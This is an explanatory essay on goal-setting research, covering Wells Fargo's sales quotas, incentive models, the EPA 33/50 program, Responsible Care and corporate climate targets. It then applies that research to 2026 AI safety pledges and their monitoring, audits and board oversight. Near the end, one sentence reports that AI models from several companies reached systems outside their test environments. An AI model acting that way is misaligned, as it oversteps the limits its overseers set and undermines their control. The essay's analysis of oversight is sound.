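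The 1.5 million were accounts for which the bank's consultants could not rule out a lack of consent. They made up about 2% of the roughly 82 million deposit accounts opened in the period, so most sales were apparently real. Staff opened fake accounts to meet a quota, even though the accounts earned the bank very little.

The quotas were also hard to meet. A 2017 investigation for the bank's independent directors found that managers called the sales targets "50/50 plans", because they expected only half of the regions to reach them. Those targets were still easier than the goals researchers use in laboratories, which about one in ten people reach. But bank employees could lose their jobs for missing a target, while students in a laboratory lose nothing. The pressure a target puts on people therefore depends on what happens to those who miss it, as well as on how difficult it is.

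Wells Fargo has no comparison group like Scotland, so we can't be sure what its staff would have done without quotas. The bank dropped its product sales goals in the autumn of 2016, and new checking accounts soon fell by around 40% from a year earlier. Some of the accounts no longer being opened would probably have been fake or unwanted, but bad publicity must also have driven away many real customers.

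### Why measured work crowds out the rest

Hospitals and bank branches both do some work that is easy to count and some that isn't. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding only the countable work can make the overall result worse, even if everyone is honest. They analyzed an employee who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

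In a simple version with invented numbers, a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she splits them evenly between tested material and untested skills, as the school asks. Students gain 10√*h* points of value from *h* hours of either kind of teaching, so the first hours on each are worth the most. The teacher's first hour beyond 40 feels to her like losing $0.20, the second like losing $0.40, and so on.

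Now the school offers the teacher $2 for every hour she spends on tested material. Moving an hour from untested to tested material earns her $2 for no extra work, so she moves all her untested hours. She also works ten extra hours, stopping there because she dislikes the tenth as much as losing $2. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the school could measure both kinds of teaching and pay $2 an hour for each.

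| Pay | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value of tested work | Value of untested work | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 89.4 |
| $2 bonus for tested work | 50 | 0 | 70.7 | 0 | 70.7 |
| $2 bonus for both | 25 | 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

After the school introduces the bonus for tested work, the teacher works 25% longer and the value of tested work rises by 58%. But the students are worse off by about a fifth, and the school has paid $100 a week for this. A school that looked only at test scores would miss the loss and think the policy had succeeded. The fixed salary does better than a bonus for tested work alone because it gives the teacher no reason to prefer either task.

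In practice, a teacher who cares about untested skills would still spend some hours on them, and a modest bonus might shift only a few hours. The damage also depends on how much the tasks compete for time. If practice for the test also improved the untested skills, a bonus for test scores could help both. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that strong incentives for one don't draw effort away from the other.

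The model concerns pay, but a target without money can have a similar effect. The proofreading students earned nothing extra for correcting grammar but still gave less attention to content.

Two older rules of thumb describe the general problem. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority tries to use it for control. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and to distort the activity it describes. Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be. Gaming made the figures for English emergency waits less accurate, but they remained useful. The best way to estimate the distortion is to compare the official number with another measure that nobody has a reason to manipulate,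 such as the patient survey.

### Does "do your best" avoid these harms?

"Do your best" avoids some of these problems. It gives people less reason to lie, because there is no threshold to narrowly miss, and it doesn't direct them away from the parts of the job that nobody counts. The proofreaders told to do their best did better work, and the students told the same in the word game made fewer false claims than those with a goal.

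But a do-your-best goal also hides poor results. The researchers could count false claims only because "nine words" had a definite meaning. Every student in the do-your-best group could have claimed to have done their best, and nobody could have shown otherwise. Scandals are therefore a biased sample. We hear about hospitals that falsified waiting times to meet a target, but a hospital without a target could make patients wait ten hours without having to falsify anything.

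The word game also shows that cheating and improvement can happen together. The paid group claimed on their answer sheets to have reached nine words in 33% of rounds, when the true figure was 24%. That is a serious exaggeration, but 24% was still twice the do-your-best group's 12%. Some of the gain probably came from the money.

The choice between a target and "do your best" therefore depends on what people would neglect and whether anyone can check the results. Lying has fairly direct remedies. Someone other than the person with the target can do the counting, and auditors can check records at random. Schweitzer and his colleagues advise managers to be especially watchful when employees are close to a goal or a deadline. Bevan and Hood recommend making inspections less predictable, since hospitals that know the measurement week can prepare for it. Ordóñez and her colleagues consider most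 such remedies untested, which is fair, but an experimenter who counted the words would clearly have stopped false claims about them.

Audits do much less to prevent neglect. An auditor who checked every waiting time at Bristol Eye Hospital could have found them all accurate and still missed the canceled follow-up appointments. Adding a target for follow-ups would help those patients, but staff might then cut back on something else. People with several difficult goals also tend to favor the ones that are easiest to count.

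Ethical Systems' *Goals Gone Wild* (2020), a short guide based on the paper of the same name, advises managers to rely less on numbers and more on employees' interest in the work. This advice makes most sense when employees already care about the result and managers can judge the work by observing it. A head teacher who sits in on lessons can tell whether a class is learning to think, even without a score. If nobody observes the lessons, a teacher who has stopped trying will send in the same report as one who is doing her best.

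## Does the finding hold for whole companies and their public pledges?

The finding holds for teams. Groups with a specific, difficult goal clearly outperform groups with a vague one, unless members pursue personal goals that conflict with the group's. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on whole companies. Companies with demanding public targets have often improved more than others, but they chose those targets, and many were probably more willing to improve from the start.

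### Teams

*The Effect of Goal Setting on Group Performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) pooled studies in which a whole group shared a goal. Groups with specific, difficult goals outperformed groups with nonspecific ones by *d* = 0.80, based on 23 results. That is nearly twice the 0.44 that Mento and colleagues calculated from 49 studies, but the margin of error is 0.35 either way, so the figure for groups could be as low as 0.45. Moderate and easy group goals also helped, though less.

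Goals for individual members can help or harm the group, depending on what the goals are. A basketball player who wants to score twenty points may shoot when she should pass, while one who wants ten assists helps the team by pursuing her goal. Kleingeld and his colleagues found that groups did much worse when members tried to maximize their own results (*d* = −1.75) and better when members tried to maximize their contribution to the group (*d* = 1.20). These averages come from only six and four results, respectively, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes.

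Vague goals have sometimes worked well in teams. In *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, Van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010) report two experiments in which groups built towers after being given individual goals, a group goal, both, or a nonspecific goal. Groups with only individual goals cooperated little and performed poorly. Groups with a nonspecific goal cooperated and performed well, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a difficult quantity goal may encourage people to take risks when a task has a time limit and needs both speed and accuracy. A team rushing to use a certain number of blocks may stack them carelessly and, if the tower falls, lose more time than it saved.

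Companies are harder to study than teams, and even the research on teams has a "striking lack" of recent field studies in organizations, according to Kleingeld and colleagues.

### Whole companies

The most direct evidence on companies is a 1994 survey by Terpstra and Rozell, *The Relationship of Goal Setting to Organizational Profitability*. Organizations that reported using goal setting more were also more profitable. Size and industry had little influence on which organizations used it, so they probably don't explain the link. But good managers may both set goals and do other things that raise profits, and a profitable company can more easily afford the staff to run a goal-setting system. Terpstra and Rozell call their results initial evidence.

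Research on management by objectives is broader but less precise. In 1991, Robert Rodgers and John Hunter pooled 70 studies and found that productivity rose in 68 of them. The average gain was 56% where senior managers were strongly committed to the system and 6% where they were not. Management by objectives combines targets with participation and regular feedback, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the targets. Organizations that enthusiastically adopt a new management system also tend to change other things at the same time.

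Testing public pledges properly would require randomly assigning companies to announce an exact target, a vague one or nothing. No one has done this, so the closest evidence comes from voluntary environmental promises. Two American programs from around 1990 are especially useful because they covered some of the same companies and federal law already required factories to report their toxic pollution every year.

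### The 33/50 program

In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut pollution from 17 toxic chemicals. The program was called 33/50 because its national goal was to cut this pollution from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The agency measured progress with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of reports that factories must file.

Each company wrote its own pledge. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, companies could aim above or below the national percentages, choose a later baseline year, and leave the program without a penalty. The EPA offered participants public recognition, including certificates. About 1,300 companies joined, only 13% of those eligible, but their factories accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 pollution.

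Not every company gave a number. Early in the program, the EPA reported that it would need clarification of many commitments before it could add them to its totals. Its final record (EPA, 1999) says that 1,066 companies set measurable goals, but in the table of results the agency could calculate a pledged reduction for only 779. The other 515 participants had made general commitments, used a different baseline, tied their goals to production or made some other promise that the agency couldn't convert into a reduction.

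The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. The table shows how much pollution from the 17 chemicals fell.

| Companies | Number | 1988–1990 (before the program) | 1990–1995 | 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge calculable against 1988 | 779 | 21.1% | 55.7% | 65.1% |
| Pledge not calculable | 515 | 17.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Did not join | 8,873 | 7.1% | 35.8% | 40.4% |

Companies with calculable pledges cut more than companies with other pledges, as goal-setting theory predicts, but the gap is only seven percentage points. Both groups did much better than the companies that stayed out. The comparison between the two groups is also imprecise, because some of the "not calculable" pledges were exact promises in other units.

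Another advantage of the calculable pledges was that the agency could tell when companies broke them. Of the 779 companies, 186 missed their targets. They had promised only slightly larger cuts than the companies that succeeded (about 52%, compared with about 47%), but they achieved 14%, compared with 73%. Nobody can say how many of the 515 other companies kept their pledges.

The national target was also easier than it looks. Pollution from the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 15% between 1988 and 1990, before the program existed. At that rate, it would have been about 44% below the 1988 level by 1995, so the program asked for a cut only about six points larger.

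### Companies choose whether to make a pledge

In the standard goal-setting experiment, researchers randomly assign who gets the target. Companies choose whether to join a program, and their reasons for joining may also affect how much they improve. This problem, called self-selection, can produce a large difference between companies that join and those that don't, even when the pledge has no effect.

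Suppose there are 100 companies. Fifty are keen and will cut pollution by 30% whatever happens, and the other fifty are reluctant and will cut it by 10%. Forty of the keen companies sign a pledge, but only ten of the reluctant ones do.

| | Keen companies | Reluctant companies | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the pledge | 40 | 10 | 26% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 40 | 14% |

The companies that signed cut pollution almost twice as much as the others, although in this example no company changed its behavior because of the pledge.

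Self-selection can also hide a real benefit. If the worst polluters join because they need the good publicity, and they are also the least willing to change, a useful program may look worthless. So we can't correct for self-selection by assuming the true effect is always smaller than the observed one.

Researchers have several partial remedies. They can check whether the two groups were already following different trends before the pledge. They can also compare each company with its own past, or use statistical models to estimate how likely each company was to join and compare those that were about equally likely. But these models can only use what researchers can observe, which doesn't include how much a chief executive cares about pollution.

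### Did the 33/50 program cause the cuts?

Between 1988 and 1990, before the first invitations to the 33/50 program went out, the companies that later joined cut their pollution by 20.5%, compared with 7.1% for those that stayed out. Companies could count cuts made since 1988 toward their pledges, so the 779 with calculable pledges had already achieved about 44% of their promised reductions by 1990.

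The change over time is more informative than the totals. Joiners' annual cuts rose from about 11% before the program to about 15% during it, while those of the companies that stayed out rose from about 4% to between 8% and 9%. Both groups improved by four or five percentage points, so a simple difference-in-differences, the method used to compare English and Scottish hospitals, shows no benefit from the program. This calculation is rough because joiners may have used up their cheapest options before 1991, and the companies that stayed out may have improved partly because the program drew attention to the 17 chemicals.

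Laws changed at the same time. The United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals from 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, because they damage the ozone layer. One of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for a fifth of the whole reduction between 1988 and 1996. The EPA points out that the other 15 still fell by half between 1988 and 1995. But Congress had also told the agency to regulate those 15 as air pollutants, so companies had another reason to act early.

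In 1994, GAO concluded that it couldn't readily attribute most of the reported cuts to the program. About 40% of the reductions up to 1992 had come before the program began, and companies that never joined had reported about 26% of them. The EPA replied that companies had cut the targeted chemicals by 29% since 1990, compared with 12% for other chemicals in the inventory, and that companies in the program had cut faster than the rest.

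Economists have since disagreed about the result. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) reviews several earlier papers. One found that joining the program reduced pollution in the chemical industry. Another found that this effect disappeared after accounting for general trends and cuts made before the program. Two more found a reduction after controlling for factors such as industry trends or other voluntary environmental measures.

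In their own analysis, Bi and Khanna used records of 12,463 factories, including which ones had made a commitment. They estimate that factories in the program cut pollution at a yearly rate about a third higher than the others. If other factories were cutting 9% a year, for example, those in the program would be cutting about 12%. The benefit came from factories that joined in 1991, and later joiners did no better than factories that stayed out.

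Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined. Pollution fell both at factories that had made their own commitment and at those that had not, and a factory's own commitment made no detectable difference. They looked within companies because the publicity went to the parent company, so a single factory had little to gain by signing.

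Both results can be right. If a chief executive's promise led managers to cut pollution at every factory, comparing factories within the same company would show no difference, even though the promise had worked. Comparing them with factories owned by other companies could reveal that effect, but researchers could also mistake a company's existing willingness to cut for an effect of the program.

The program most likely sped up cuts at some large companies that joined early, but most of the national reduction would probably have happened anyway. The EPA sent its first invitations to the largest polluters and focused its follow-up on them, so the early joiners' success may have owed as much to persistent officials as to the percentage targets.

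### Responsible Care

In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the American chemical industry, launched a program called Responsible Care. A 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

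*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the codes as setting standards "for inputs but not for outputs", meaning they specified what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, was an open-ended pledge. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have met it by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices.

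Companies graded their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. According to one of the association's publications, they could move "at the pace that's right for them". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had not expelled any company for poor performance. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

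King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, using Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They predicted each factory's pollution from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the factory by how far its actual pollution was above or below the prediction.

The companies that joined were bigger and better known, and they polluted more than expected for their size and type. Members then improved more slowly than non-members in the researchers' main models. When the researchers compared each company with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, which were few because most members had belonged from the start. Members did not improve faster than non-members in any model.

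The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted pollution by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members made faster progress, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by directing public attention to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their pollution more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier and the easy reductions appear to run out sooner.

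Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied the years 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the average factory owned by a member polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than it would have if its owner had not been a member. Two research teams using different statistical methods have therefore found no benefit from the program in its early years.

### Comparing the two programs

The two programs differed in several ways besides their goals, as the table shows, so comparing them is only roughly like running the standard experiment on companies. One program set percentages and dates, the other asked for continual effort, and only the first has any evidence of success.

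| | 33/50 program | Responsible Care, early years |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | A government agency | The industry's trade association |
| Target | 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, nationally | None |
| Each company's promise | Written by the company, often with a number | Adopt the codes and keep improving |
| Measure of progress | Pollution reported under federal law | Companies' own ratings of how well they had followed the codes |
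| Penalty for failure | None | Expulsion in theory, but never used |
| Joiners compared with others | Cut faster, but researchers dispute the cause | Improved no faster, and perhaps more slowly |

A large chemical company could also belong to both programs at once. The two groups overlapped, so we can't treat them as separate experiments.

King and Lenox blame the weak results of Responsible Care on the lack of penalties rather than the lack of targets. Without penalties, they write, bad performers may join a voluntary program to hide among good ones (adverse selection), or members may adopt its outward form without doing the work (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation while others pay for it.

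The nuclear power industry's experience supports their argument. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also relied on self-regulation, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But it had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

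The lack of penalties can't be the whole explanation, because the 33/50 program had none either. If that program did speed up some cuts, its numeric target and deadline probably helped, along with data that anyone could check. If it didn't, then neither program worked, and we can't learn anything about targets by comparing them.

In response to the criticism, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the association had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programs often use third parties to check on members, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The industry's changes were mainly about checking,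 so they don't show what would have happened if it had set a specific target.

### Corporate climate targets

Companies now make greenhouse gas pledges on a much larger scale. A report by the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025 (summarized in Tonello, 2026, *Emission Impossible*). The figure was 34% for the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies. The Conference Board considers many of these targets at risk.

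Almost all of these pledges state a number and a year, so researchers can study which kinds of exact target go with real cuts. In 2016, Ioannis Ioannou, Shelley Xin Li and George Serafeim studied target difficulty using data that companies had reported to CDP, an organization that collects environmental information. Companies with harder targets completed a larger percentage of them. Because a harder target calls for a bigger cut, the difference in actual cuts can be much larger than the difference in completion. A company that got 60% of the way to a 10% cut would have reduced its emissions by 6%, while one that got 70% of the way to a 30% cut would have reduced them by 21%.

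The result resembles the experimental finding that hard goals beat easy ones, but self-selection could also explain it, because a company's existing plans can determine both its target and its result. A power company that already plans to close its coal plants can announce an ambitious target and meet it, while a company with no such plans will announce a modest target and may still miss it.

*Managing Carbon Aspirations* (Frederik Dahlmann, Layla Branicki and Stephen Brammer, 2019) found that having a target made no overall difference to companies' emissions in a large international sample. However, companies did cut emissions significantly if their targets were more ambitious, had longer time frames or covered absolute emissions.

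An absolute target limits a company's total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or revenue. A cement maker that promises to cut emissions per ton of cement by 20% can keep its promise while it doubles production and emits 60% more in total. An intensity target is just as specific as an absolute one, but it doesn't limit total emissions, which are what affect the climate.

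Dahlmann and his colleagues argue that a target's features reveal what the company intended when setting it. An ambitious absolute target is a sign that the company means to act, while a weak one may be public relations. They don't claim that good targets cause good behavior, and on their view outsiders can learn a lot from a pledge even if writing it down changed nothing. The result on longer time frames fits this explanation better than it fits goal-setting theory, since near-term goals usually work better in experiments. Companies with serious plans may need longer to rebuild their factories.

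Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, identified 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, which leaves 633 that met theirs.

The failure rate would be 9% if every company whose target disappeared had in fact met it, and 39% if none had. The true rate is probably closer to 39%, because a company that meets its target has good reason to announce it. Some companies may also have met their targets only because the pandemic reduced travel and production that year.

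Finnair, the Finnish national airline, didn't mention its 2020 climate target in its financial statements when the year came, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then it had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The failures drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found media coverage of only three of the 88 companies' failures. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant reaction in share prices or trading, no significant harm to the failed companies' media coverage or environmental ratings, and no significant increase in shareholder proposals. Journalists mostly relied on what companies disclosed about their own results. By contrast, companies'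 media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced their 2020 targets.

A company gains from announcing a target and loses little by missing or dropping it, so it has a reason to announce ambitious targets that it may not try to reach. The researchers could identify the failures because the targets had numbers and dates, and because they checked several years later.

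### What carries over from a person to a company

Some of the findings about individuals carry over fairly well. A stated level lets outsiders see a shortfall, whether in a student's word count or a company's emissions. Targets also appear to direct companies' attention, as they do people's. Between 1990 and 1995, the 33/50 chemicals that Congress had not effectively banned fell by 40%, while inventory chemicals outside the program fell by 25%. New regulations may explain some of this gap, but the pattern resembles that of the drivers who improved most on the one measure for which they had a goal.

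The side effects can carry over too, and a company could game the metric without filing a false report. The inventory covered only about 320 of the roughly 70,000 chemicals in commercial use. GAO warned that a company could reduce its reported pollution by switching to an equally toxic chemical that wasn't on the list.

Other parts of the research don't transfer as easily. A goal exists in a person's mind, and a company is made up of many people whose goals may differ. The chief executive may sign a climate pledge while a factory manager's bonus depends on output. The pledge affects emissions only if somebody turns it into goals, budgets and feedback for the people who run the equipment. The team experiments suggest the risk if nobody does, since members who pursue their own results can leave the group worse off than if it had no individual goals.

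A company also chooses how difficult its goal is, whereas an experimenter sets the difficulty from other people's results. The company knows more than outsiders do about what it was going to achieve anyway, so it can promise slightly less than it forecasts and still look ambitious. Students and engineers who helped to choose their goals could do this too, but the researchers had those participants' earlier scores and could see whether the goals were easy.

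Nobody can replace the goal halfway through a laboratory session, but a company's climate target may last fifteen years, during which the people who announced it can retire and their successors can revise it. Even the truck drivers' gains, which lasted nine months, are weak evidence of whether a company will keep a pledge under several chief executives.

The experiments are a better guide when someone outside the company sets the target and holds the company accountable for meeting it, as the British government did with England's ambulance services.

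## What does the research predict for an AI safety pledge that sets no target?

Goal-setting research suggests that companies will put very different amounts of effort into such a pledge and that most will judge their own effort sufficient. Work with exact targets, such as product releases, will tend to come before safety work. The research also suggests that companies will file fewer false reports than they would under a hard target, and that vague wording will hurt performance most where everyone already knows what to do. These predictions are inferences from experiments on individuals and small teams. They also assume that companies accept the goal, and some may have chosen vague wording to avoid committing to one.

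### Three pledges

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", such as bias and loss of privacy. Others were more concrete. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the companies also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.

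The companies also promised security testing before release, but only for some systems. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the White House applied such commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Nobody defined "overall more powerful", so a company had some room to decide which of its models counted.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

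- "Robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor who assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then worked out the text with them privately. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten, including "Prudence at the frontier is common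 sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design".

The text under these headings is sometimes more definite. One passage calls for people to be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or legal rights. Other passages are loose, such as the line that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The drafters came closest to a fixed level when they mentioned absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. But they added that these limits would require an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

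The table compares the three texts as the companies first agreed to them.

| | 2023 commitment on societal risks | Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level to reach | None | None for the controls; zero, by implication, for unintended hacking | None |
| Date | None | None | None |
| Measure | None | None; auditors check whether controls work "as intended" | None |
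| Who reports progress | Nobody | Internal team and outside auditor, to a board committee | Nobody |

On December 3, the companies met the Trump administration's AI task force and set dates for parts of the Joint Commitment. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by December 31. They also agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). For the board committee, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" convene it by the end of January.

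In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The accord is no longer purely open-ended, because it has dates for setting up the checks, but it doesn't specify how well they should work.

### What critics and defenders think of the wording

Defenders mostly present the texts as a first step. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters after the signing that "this is a start". Londono (2026) defends the accord's flexibility in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government. He calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves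 important questions open.

Critics object more to the lack of consequences than to the wording. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but said that companies can't go on deciding what happens by themselves. Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

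The evidence on ambulances supports the critics. England, Wales and Scotland had the same response-time target, but only England, which published ratings, met it. An exact number in the Joint Commitment might therefore achieve little unless someone published the results or punished failure.

Thesis9 suggests a more modest benefit. Campaigners and journalists can compare a company's conduct with what it endorsed in front of a head of state. This works well for the passage on appeals to a human, since a journalist can find out whether a bank or hospital offers one, but badly for "prudence at the frontier", because a company can describe almost any release as prudent.

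IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but also wants engineers to make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and to test and monitor systems as they change. His requests are closer to goals than the principles are, though they still set no target levels.

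### How two companies can keep the same promise

Consider the 2023 promise to "prioritize research on societal risks". Northfield and Southmere are invented companies that have both signed it.

| | Northfield (invented) | Southmere (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff studying societal risks last year | 100 | 2 |
| Staff studying societal risks now | 80 | 4 |
| Share of technical staff now | 8% | 0.4% |
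| Change over the year | −20% | +100% |
| Studies published this year | 12 | 1 |
| Effect on products | Delayed a release by a month to fix a bias its researchers found | None |

Southmere has four people on the subject and one paper. Northfield has twenty times as many people and delayed a product because of their findings. But Southmere can truthfully announce that it doubled its team in a year, while Northfield has to explain a cut. Both can claim to have prioritized the research, and under the pledge's wording, outsiders can't contradict either.

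An exact target would show whether each company had kept its pledge, but the result would depend on the measure. If the companies had promised to keep at least 5% of their technical staff on societal risks, Northfield would have kept its promise and Southmere would have broken it. A promise to expand the team by half each year would reverse the result. The people who write a target therefore need to know what they want more of, or they may reward the company that does less of it.

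### Uneven effort

Exact goals mainly reduce the differences between people's results, so real companies that interpret a vague pledge for themselves should vary widely in what they do. Northfield and Southmere are an extreme example of this variation.

Wide variation in what the signatories do wouldn't prove much by itself, because their businesses differ. Nvidia mainly sells chips and has less reason than OpenAI to study how a chatbot affects its users. A better test would compare clauses that the same companies signed. All six signatories of the Joint Commitment now have the same deadline for hiring an auditor, but the commitment doesn't specify how "robust" their controls must be. If the research applies here, nearly all of them will hire an auditor at about the same time, while the strength of their controls will vary much more.

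The prediction would fail if the controls turned out to be about equally strong across companies. That could happen even without a target, because AI companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and sell to many of the same customers, so they may settle on similar practices.

The company could also hire an auditor on time and still get poor audits. It would meet the deadline whether it gave the auditor two weeks and a few documents or a permanent office inside the company. Hiring an auditor is a specific goal but an easy one for a company of this size, and easy goals rarely improve performance.

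The research also can't say how large any of these effects would be, because safety has no agreed unit of output.

### Generous self-assessment

People told to do their best accept a wide range of results, so we should expect a company with a vague pledge to nearly always conclude that it has kept it, and its managers may sincerely believe this. Southmere has four researchers, up from two last year, and that can feel like real progress to the people who fought for the extra jobs.

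To test this, outsiders could write a checklist before looking at any company, grade every signatory with it, and compare their grades with the companies' own statements. The companies should look better in their own statements than in the outsiders' grades, with the widest gap on the vaguest clauses. If companies admitted falling short on vague clauses as often as on exact ones, that would count against the prediction. The test has to compare vague clauses with exact ones because companies dislike admitting failure on exact targets too, as the vanishing climate targets for 2020 showed.

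Public statements can't show whether managers are lenient with themselves or only careful about publicity, but internal documents could. If staff privately think the company is falling short while its press office claims success, the problem is dishonesty rather than a low standard, and goal-setting research explains little about it.

### Drift toward goals with numbers

George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said at the launch of the Dumfries House Principles that developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". The research gives reason to doubt that this will happen by itself, because people tend to neglect work that has no goal or is harder to count. AI companies have release dates, revenue plans and rivals' test scores to beat, so safety work without a numerical target has to compete with work that has them.

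Safety testing can be cut without anyone deciding that safety matters less. Suppose a safety team needs thirty days to test a new model and the company plans to release it in twenty. If the release date is firm and the length of testing isn't, the team will cut a third of its tests. A promise to test thoroughly wouldn't prevent this, since twenty days of testing can also count as thorough.

Researchers could use company records to count how often a company delayed a release to finish tests and how often it cut tests short to meet a release date. Repeated delays that no exact rule required would be strong evidence against the prediction. Researchers could also track the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety. A falling share would fit the prediction, though it could also mean that tests needed fewer resources than before.

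If a pledge sets a single exact safety target, other safety work might still be neglected. The Joint Commitment's signatories have a date for hiring an auditor but none for fixing what the auditor finds. Staff who are short of time in December will probably work on the auditor's contract first and leave the fixes until later.

### No correction along the way

Feedback does little for people who have no standard to compare it with. A board that learns its company ran 400 safety tests last quarter can't do much with the number, because it doesn't know whether 400 is a lot.

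Companies with vague pledges can therefore be expected to change course mainly after accidents, lawsuits or bad publicity, and seldom after routine reviews. The wording of the Joint Commitment fits this pattern. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the promise about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. A company that increased its effort because a routine review found it too low, without any incident or outside pressure, would be evidence against this prediction.

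The Joint Commitment provides for feedback through auditors and a board committee. But the auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. Suppose one company designs its monitoring to check 5% of what its AI agents do and achieves that, while another aims for 50% and reaches 45%. The auditor would approve the first company's controls and find fault with the second's, although the second company checks nine times as much.

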